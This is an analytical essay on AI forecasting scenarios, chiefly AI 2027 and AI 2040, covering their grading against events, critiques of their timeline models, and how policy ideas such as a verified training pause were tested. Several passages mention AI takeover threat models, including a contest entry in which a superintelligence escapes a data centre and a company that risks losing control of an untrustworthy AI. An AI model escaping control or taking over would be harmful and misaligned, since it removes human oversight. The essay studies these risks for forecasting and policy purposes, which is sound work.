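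Suppose Ann's median for superintelligence is 2045, and she is reading a scenario by Bob in which it arrives in 2030. She imagines that his first two stages have happened, and her median stays at 2045. In his third stage, AI does most AI research by 2028. If imagining this too moves her median to 2031, she and Bob agree about what automated research would lead to but disagree about whether it will come so soon. If her median stays at 2045, they disagree about what automated research would lead to. Kokotajlo had complained about readers who accepted his whole story for 2026 but still expected advanced AI to be decades away. Asking them how each stage would change their median would have exposed the disagreement immediately.

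The method can mislead, because each story is only one of the futures its writer considers possible. Two people who both think 2027 and 2029 equally likely for some breakthrough might pick different years and appear to disagree. Two others might write the same events for opposite reasons. If one story has the same events as the other but three years later, the dates differ from the start even though the writers agree about the order of events. Comparing stages instead of dates avoids this problem. Also, if two stories match until 2029, nothing that happens before then can show which writer understood AI better.

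Kokotajlo's group has run a quick version of the exercise, in which participants get three hours to write a scenario and another hour to read one another's. Once, the organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest, so that people could walk along it. He found the scenarios a wonderful way to start conversations. He can't publish them because the participants wrote under a confidentiality rule, but the organisers of the five-stage workshop put six scenarios from it online. People with even less time can accept *AI 2027* up to the point where they disagree and write their own continuation, which he calls "fanfiction".

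### A contest with few good entries

The AI Futures Project tried to get more people to write scenarios by offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its own. It also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast. About 15 people submitted scenarios, and Kokotajlo described most of them as very low quality. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global government. Other entries skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered.

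The team knew of some scenarios that met its standard, including *A History of the Future* by Rudolf Laine. Kokotajlo praised it for going period by period and covering politics, ordinary life and the technology. But more than a year after *AI 2027* came out, Lifland was still disappointed that so little good work had built on it, given how much attention it had received.

Kokotajlo judged the entries mainly on plausibility, so anyone whose view of the future was far from his own was at a disadvantage. A poor entry also doesn't show that its author learned nothing. Kokotajlo tells beginners that they will learn something from trying, and that could be true of the person who wrote about the Pope. But nobody has reported what the entrants thought before and after writing.

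Kokotajlo would most like to hear from people at AI companies, especially optimists. He says many employees expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy making it happen to write about it. He wants the optimists to describe how things will go well in at least a tenth as much detail as his team gave. On the day of the interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay with predictions for 2025, 2026 and 2027. Kokotajlo was disappointed that it contained so little about how to make AI safe or who would control it.

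### Human decisions left out of the story

Huang criticised *AI 2027* on Twitter soon after it appeared, then discussed it at length with the writer Jessica Dai in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang mainly objects that the story makes the future seem like something that happens to people. Companies replace their workers with AI once it is good enough, as if no manager had to decide to do it. Safety researchers who are terrified of untrustworthy AI let it do their safety research without enough checks. The first explicit choice in the story is a committee vote that could go 6–4 either way, so two people's votes decide the fate of humanity.

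Dai and Huang wanted *AI 2027* to show where a different decision would have changed the outcome, and perhaps to let readers explore many branches. It gives readers a finished path instead of letting them make choices and see the consequences, as players in a tabletop exercise do. Dai could not tell from it what its authors wanted anyone to do.

Huang reports that Kokotajlo replied on Twitter that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doubted the scenario would have that much influence. He said his team would publish policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who had already seen where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought Kokotajlo was underrating his own influence and asked why the team had not waited and published everything together.

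This argument is mostly about readers, but it also applies to writers. Kokotajlo says that writing a year-by-year story forces the author to face questions such as "Who decided to lay off these workers, and why that month?" Where the published text doesn't answer such a question, the team may have discussed it and cut the answer for length, or the question may never have come up. If it never came up, writing the story didn't have the effect he claims.

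Dai and Huang object to only some forecasts. Huang would rather have a good explanation of how the world works than an accurate date. Dai came to think that a long scenario might be better than a bare probability, since it at least shows how an outcome could come about. Kokotajlo gives much the same reason for recommending scenarios.

### Research, guesswork and advocacy

*AI 2027* prominently presents its authors' credentials and earlier successes, and it comes with long research supplements. Huang found it very hard to connect specific claims in the story to specific parts of that research. Dai recalled school debating competitions where students cited sources for every link in a causal chain and still reached the absurd conclusion that passing or rejecting some law would lead to human extinction.

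The authors' own account supports part of this criticism. The computing figures came from months of research, the AI's goals were one hypothesis among several, and the 2028 election result was a guess, but AI 2027 narrates all three with the same confidence. Lifland points out that the scenario has caveats in its introduction, expandable boxes and footnotes. These apply to the story in general. Labelling each major event with a term such as "trend", "expert opinion" or "guess" would have shown readers which parts to rely on, and made the writers decide which label fit each event.

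The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* criticizes speculative non-fiction about AGI more broadly. It argues that novelists are usually more careful about complexity and that few of them claim to be prophets. Kokotajlo takes nearly the opposite view and considers most fiction dangerous to learn from.

Recht objects that people frame scenarios to advance their own goals, which Sun summarizes as confusing empiricism with advocacy. Sun doubts that this explains *AI 2027*, since its authors gave dates and will be mocked for every miss, and they presumably don't want everyone to die. The AI Futures Project says its priorities are, in order, being correct, explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly, and "maybe" reaching particular powerful groups.

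Sincerity is only a partial answer, because honest people can choose their plots selectively too. Huang noticed that the forces driving the story are the ones AI safety researchers already worried about. That could be because those researchers are right, or because people with the same worries wrote the story. Reviews by sceptics help with this problem. Competing scenarios by people with other worries would help more, so it is a loss that the contest entries were weak.

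A scenario can also work as advocacy without its authors intending it. According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, people broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. Vice-President Vance said in an interview that he had read it. Kokotajlo shares some of this concern, and expects AI companies to cite *AI 2027* when they raise money and to use the scenario's Chinese competitor as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. He thinks they would find another excuse without it, and that the benefits of public discussion are much greater, but he told Sun that the worry "does keep me up at night a bit".

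### One path among many

A single detailed path can look more certain than its authors believe it to be. The critic titotal made this objection along with a critique of the team's forecasting model. Dai and Huang raised it about a chart in the supplements. Huang asked why the chart should draw readers' attention to one line if the uncertainty around it covers the whole plot. *Comments on AI 2027* found no reason to present only one precise story when the scenario's writers did not think it especially likely.

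One commenter replied there that a precise story contains "gears that can be reused in other hypotheticals". The thought about trailing companies is one example. Kokotajlo's own answer is to write more scenarios, enough that readers would see a tree of possible futures and be less likely to mistake one branch for a prophecy. The team wrote a second ending partly because it feared that a single one would make it look too confident. The second ending helps show uncertainty about whether AI takes over, but both endings share the same events up to late 2027, so readers still see only one path to AGI.

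The authors were much less certain than the story sounds. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet them that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate, as of April 2028, than *What 2026 looks like*. Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* is at least as accurate and collect $100 if it isn't. The bet favours the team if they have a better than one in nine chance of winning, but a colleague who disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet wrote that the team were "basically giving money away".

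Many readers focused on the year anyway. Lifland thinks the title contributed to this, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the front page saying it did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when an AI would outperform the best programmers moved later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026.

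Kokotajlo's median moved past 2027 while he and his colleagues were still writing a story set in that year. This suggests that he did not become attached to the story's path, as writers can, especially after working on one for more than a year.

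## How AI 2027 has been graded against events

*What 2026 looks like* left graders to decide what counted as a prediction. The AI Futures Project filled *AI 2027* with figures it could check later, hoping to use the results to correct its forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported the first results in the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

The forecasters write a detailed trajectory of how the future will go, wait a while, and then check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, and speed up or slow down the forecast to match. The method works only if the plot is roughly right. If governments had banned large training runs in 2025, for example, it would make little sense to ask how fast the story was coming true.

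The speed estimate is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. If a company takes eight months to reach a revenue that it reaches in six months in the scenario, the multiplier for revenue is 6/8, or 0.75. In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
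| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leader's margin over American competitors | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was 72% at the start of the story, and AI systems made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the story, but investors took about four months longer than predicted to value OpenAI at $500 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the size of the largest single training run, which companies keep secret.

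The worst result was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. After *AI 2027* came out, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that they had set their starting figure too high. AI Futures Project later explained that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. They thought uplift had grown considerably during the year, but it had hardly moved when measured against the story, because a pace multiplier doesn't separate a lower starting point from slower growth.

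They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, but some of those were easy to get right. For instance, the story's description of how a company trains a chatbot to follow a written specification was already true when they published the story.

### What goes into the average

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was relatively fast. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean pace of 75% of the scenario's and a median of 84%. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%.

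Suppose seven computing predictions are on schedule and eight others, two in each of four categories, are moving at half the predicted speed. Averaging all 15 predictions gives (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. Averaging the five categories gives (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland had a sensible reason for preferring categories. They are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have, and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it. Still, they chose the weights after the results were in, and could have avoided the problem by publishing the weights with the story.

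In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), depending on the measures used and how they were averaged. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Part of the rise may come from a change in what the three measured, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, for SWE-bench Verified, had been among the story's clearest misses. They also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data, and began estimating uplift separately for public and internal AI systems.

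### Stretching the timetable

In the story, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. This takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after the story's publication in April 2025. If real events move at a constant p times the story's pace, an event the story places m months after publication happens after m/p months. At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff begins after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, in December 2027, and ends after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, in mid-2029.

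| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

Using the 65% headline figure instead of the 84% median shifts the projected start of the takeoff by seven months and its end by almost a year.

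Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the dates for 65% because they expected AI companies' computing power and research staff, which had been growing very quickly, to grow more slowly in future. They set their separate mathematical model to reproduce those dates if growth did not slow, then put the slowdown back in. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Dividing by a constant also stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 18. The takeoff in the story is fast because AI has taken over AI research, which had not happened in 2025, so revenue and test scores from that year are poor evidence for stretching it. Kokotajlo's median for this stage was about one year and Lifland's was about two. They could agree completely about the pace so far and still disagree about the length of the takeoff, which is the most important part of the story.

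### The curve that did not come from the model

METR's coding time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their April 2025 model in which an AI better than the best programmers arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

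titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, had drawn attention to the curve in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critique leaves the plot alone and examines the model that the team offered in support of its dates. One version of that model starts with AI that can do 15-minute tasks and asks when it will be able to do tasks long enough to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years and another forecaster at a month and a half. Each gave about a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which the time horizon doubles after 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

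This curve has a strange property. The doubling times add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into less than four years, after which AI can do tasks of any length. This is true wherever the curve starts. When a Reddit user changed the simulation's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

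titotal accepts that a curve can be useful for a few years even if it later becomes absurd, but wanted a good reason for choosing this one. The team's main conceptual argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% figure without allowing for any uncertainty in it, although it strongly affected the result.

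The model did not match the past well either. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI research was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The team's preferred version of the model was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The write-up fitted a curve to past scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland said the fitted curve had "informed" these dates. At first titotal called this part of the write-up a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the write-up's tables.

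No version of the model had produced the published graph. Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Kokotajlo and Alexander had been plotting new AI systems on it and describing the match as weak evidence for their prediction. After the criticism, Lifland compared the graph with real runs of the model and agreed that it was not representative.

Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it came out and agreed to several changes. But the team replied that its model was still the least bad available, and that publishing it had let others see and criticise the reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but finds that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, warning that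 it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The multiplier of 1.04 is weak evidence for the model. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell them apart on past data. The time horizon reached infinity by 2030 on one curve and a few months on the other. Less than a year of new data does little to decide between such curves.

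A bad model does not make the plot of AI 2027 wrong, and the story was nearly finished before METR published its data. But many readers took the scenario seriously because it seemed to rest on careful modelling, and the modelling supported it much less than it appeared to.

### What changed the authors' minds

Since late 2025 the team has mostly forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved a long way:

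| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland had ended up almost where he began. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR had improved its test, and new AI systems had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, impressed him so much that he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The team mentioned the 65% pace afterwards as additional support.

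In August the forecasters added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programming. The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers and doesn't require imagining any of the events along the way. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

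Kokotajlo also adjusted his August forecast to account for the scenario. At 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so he moved the model's date "one month sooner", AI Futures Project reports. He found it encouraging that the scenario and the three modelling methods gave similar dates. But the same few people had written the story and chosen the numbers for the models, and they acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

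A much larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

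All the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, since the company would have to prefer AI to a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They say METR's report influenced them most.

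In this update, the estimated AI-driven speed-up was 1.7 times, a level *AI 2027* does not reach until about April 2027, or month 24. The update came in month 19, so this measure was five months ahead of the scenario, with a multiplier of 24/19, or about 1.3. In February, uplift had been further behind than any other component. The two measures differ somewhat, since the earlier one covered only software research, and all these figures are rough estimates. Even so, assuming a constant pace of 75% would have produced a badly wrong forecast of the AI-driven speed-up, which drives the rest of the plot.

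The team then used a method closely related to its four-step one. From the many possible histories that its model generates, it kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because the histories that passed both tests had slower growth. Comparing reality with many simulated histories avoids having to stretch a single story, but a simulated history contains no politics and no characters who might make a surprising decision.

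A written scenario made it easy for Kokotajlo's team to express how surprising the report was, but the report also changed the minds of some people who had not written *AI 2027*. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several changed forecasts, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### How forecasters did without a story

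At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would be by the end of that year. The 421 participants answered separate questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
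| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecaster predicted test scores well without having to say how AI would reach them. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters who wrote a scenario and those who didn't all expected scores to keep climbing towards the top of the range, but progress slowed.

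*AI 2027* predicted revenue better than the survey did. Its figure for OpenAI was 10% too low, while the survey's median for the three companies together was about half the true figure. Writing a story may help here, because the author has to explain how a company pays for its enormous data centres, while someone answering a separate question about revenue does not. But the survey also gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure for the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion, and that tripling it, the fastest growth many respondents assumed, would have given $19.2 billion. That is still much too low, so the out-of-date figure explains only part of the error.

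The survey's respondents are an imperfect comparison group. The organisers recruited them mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so many already shared much of the outlook behind *AI 2027*. Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

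Other groups expected slower progress. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

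The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, while noting that it described the year its authors thought most likely, not their median. It somewhat overestimated the pace of progress, while most other forecasts greatly underestimated it. Its revenue forecasts eventually became too low. It gave its leading company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

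What AI 2027 got right could be due to writing a scenario or to expecting fast progress. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well without writing a scenario. When progress is fast, anyone who expected fast progress will look good, whatever their method. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare people who had the same expectations about speed, only some of whom had written scenarios.

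Forecasters who did not write scenarios have also learned from their mistakes. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often split the difference between it and the older one. He had stopped by the end of the year, and his forecasts improved. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed an earlier argument that AI might handle eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump, so he rejected the most aggressive possibility.

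He and others later found errors in the opposite direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on programming tasks with easily checked results seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, while its author had expected it to be about four times as long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher abandoned a forecast for the end of 2026 in February of that year, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. They could identify their errors because they had written down numbers with dates.

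### Capabilities, politics and public opinion

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written in autumn 2025, estimated that progress was about one month behind the *AI 2027* story, since nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September. The story had been out for about six months, so events had covered about five months of it in six, or about 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a takeoff due to begin in January 2027 would begin in May.

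Johannes Haus, who works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the authors, runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*. He uses AI agents to collect evidence on each prediction and approves every change of status himself. In April 2026 he counted 53 predictions:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Haus reports that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the nine that nobody could test yet raises this to 61%. Also leaving out the "emerging" ones, on the grounds that the evidence is still unclear, raises it to 87%. All three percentages are correct and differ only in which predictions they count, which is a good reason to look at the predictions individually.

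Haus noticed that most of the AI abilities predicted in *AI 2027* were arriving later than predicted, while several developments in security and government had come earlier. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own. In the story, an AI called Agent-2 reaches this level in early 2027, about a year later. Relations between AI companies and the US Department of Defense had also moved faster than in the story. In these cases *AI 2027* predicted the consequences of the technology too late, although the usual worry was that it predicted the technology itself too early.

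*AI 2027* did badly on China. In a chapter for mid-2026 called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority. By August its authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened, and counted the chapter as a miss. Some of its details held up. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story. In March 2026, traders on a small Manifold prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research, and a 70% chance that the leading company would reach the story's revenue of $45 billion.

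The largest numerical error in AI 2027 was about public attention to AI. The scenario's measure was a survey, which showed no progress, although its authors thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year before. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters can always find a better measure after a miss, and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern too. People who spend their days thinking about AI seem to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, whether or not they write scenarios.

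The co-forecasters at FutureSearch had warned about politics on the day *AI 2027* came out. They expected the main milestones much later, with a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder. Their *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) argues that experiments would slow AI research down, that companies might put customers ahead of automating their own research, and that slower progress would give governments more time to intervene. According to FutureSearch, the *AI 2027* team left early intervention out "for the sake of the narrative", though it might turn out to matter more than anything else. If so, the story form did some harm by leading the team to omit a consideration that people had already raised.

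Until August 2026, the team's documents implied that its dates allowed for political delays, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. They now all forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes their probabilities clearer, but if a government slows AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

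## Writing a scenario to test a policy: AI 2040

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, announced that its next scenario would describe what the US government ought to do about AI, and explained why it was putting policy advice into a story. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing any proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The team thinks that many proposals fail this test, and that writers find the weak points of a proposal by attempting the story.

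The writer keeps asking what happens next and "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If two countries agree to stop building advanced AI and one could gain a lot by cheating, the writer has to explain why it doesn't cheat, or let it cheat and continue from there. If an actor goes against its own interests, as people sometimes do, the story should give the reason.

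Scenario planners write several futures to prepare for whatever happens, while scenario scrutiny tests and improves one plan. The team lists six weaknesses it can expose:

| Weakness | Example | What the writer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine words with little content | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | Who would run the project, and how |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | Which jobs remain once AI can do the new ones too |
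| A goal with no sequel | Beating China to AGI | What the US does with a one-year lead |
| Actors who ignore their incentives | An international safety agreement | Why no country tries to get out of it |
| An inconsistency | A pause that relies on missing technology | Who builds the technology, and when |
| Missing the main problem | Making AI companies liable for harm | Whether the law affects the most dangerous decision |

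### A liability law, step by step

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, however careful they were. Some company probably delays a risky product because its customers could sue, which means the law is working so far.

By 2027, though, events look the same as in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's best AI is speeding up the company's research fifty-fold, but OpenBrain can't tell whether the AI is trustworthy. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can carry on and risk losing control of the AI, or shut it down and lose its lead. AI Futures Project looks for a way liability would affect this decision and finds none. One likely explanation is that OpenBrain uses the AI only internally, so no customer has a reason to sue. Falling behind would also hurt the company immediately, while a lawsuit might take years. And if the AI takes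 over, there may be no courts left to award damages.

A supporter of the law could rewrite it, perhaps by making companies buy insurance before they use a powerful AI internally, and then ask what the Chinese competitor does in the meantime. Or the supporter could say that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. The team accepts this answer, but suggests writing a scenario in which the law does make a difference and noticing how contrived the events had to be.

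The supporter could also reject the story. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts survive and companies do pay. The same law then passes the test, so the two sides have to argue about which future is more likely. They may have disagreed about that from the start without realising it.

### A pause that nobody could check

The team's example of an inconsistency came from its own draft, and it is the clearest documented case of writing changing a plan. The team wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than the best programmers. While writing this, it realised that each country would need to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme for Covid vaccines. The team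 says this also changed its real-world policy priorities.

This is better evidence than most of what the authors have said about *AI 2027*, because they described a specific gap and a specific change nine months before the scenario came out. It is still their own account, and an arms control expert would probably have asked about verification without needing a story. But someone making an abstract argument can list verification as a requirement without working out when the devices must be built. In a dated story, the devices have to exist by the time the pause depends on them, so somebody has to start building them years earlier.

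The finished scenario, the 90-page *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared on 9 July 2026. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Larsen led the work and had the final say on its content, according to the guide *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). In the story, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal, which China accepts. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments stop it from advancing while researchers work on making it safe. In 2040 governments cautiously let it advance again.

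The deal in the published story starts with crude checks. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Meanwhile, all new training stops, which is presumably easier to check than a rule allowing some kinds of training. Companies can keep running their existing AI systems while each side fits the other's data centres with devices for checking that nobody is training new ones, and research restarts in 2030.

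In Hamamoto's year-by-year summary, governments improve their verification methods during the pause rather than in a crash programme before the deal, so the plan depends less on the technology being ready in time. The team's one-page summary for policymakers, published in September, still lists verification research among the things to do now.

The gap still exists in the real world. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In the story, governments go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Cost is probably not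 the main obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo argued that the US should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thinks Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. This is a bigger change than the crash programme, but he made it within three weeks of publication, and it may have come as much from other people's criticism as from writing the scenario.

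### The costs the authors concede

A writer can't easily show in a story how confident they are about each event. The team notes how awkward it would be to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers also can't tell which details the plan depends on, so they may argue about ones that don't matter. The team adds footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements to address these problems.

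People still misread *AI 2040* despite its more than a dozen supplements. Hamamoto first presented 42% as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, then corrected this. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the US attempts Plan A. The team puts the chance of Plan A happening at only 3–15%. Axios' *First look* (2026) reduced the whole plan to "slow everything down". James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, attacked the story's 50% economic growth in a single year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the economic forecasts too optimistic, but thinks slower growth would barely affect the recommendations.

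When a scenario gives advice, unlike a pure forecast, readers can't easily tell whether the writers expect an event, such as China agreeing to something, or merely hope for it. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained about this. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team said it wished it had done better and pointed to a supplement on its assumptions. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, made a similar criticism under the title "Selective Optimism". He also suggested removing the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040, but Mowshowitz replied that critics would then complain about the lack of dates. As with *AI 2027*, labels on the major events would probably help more than another supplement. Here the labels would mark each event as hoped for, expected or assumed.

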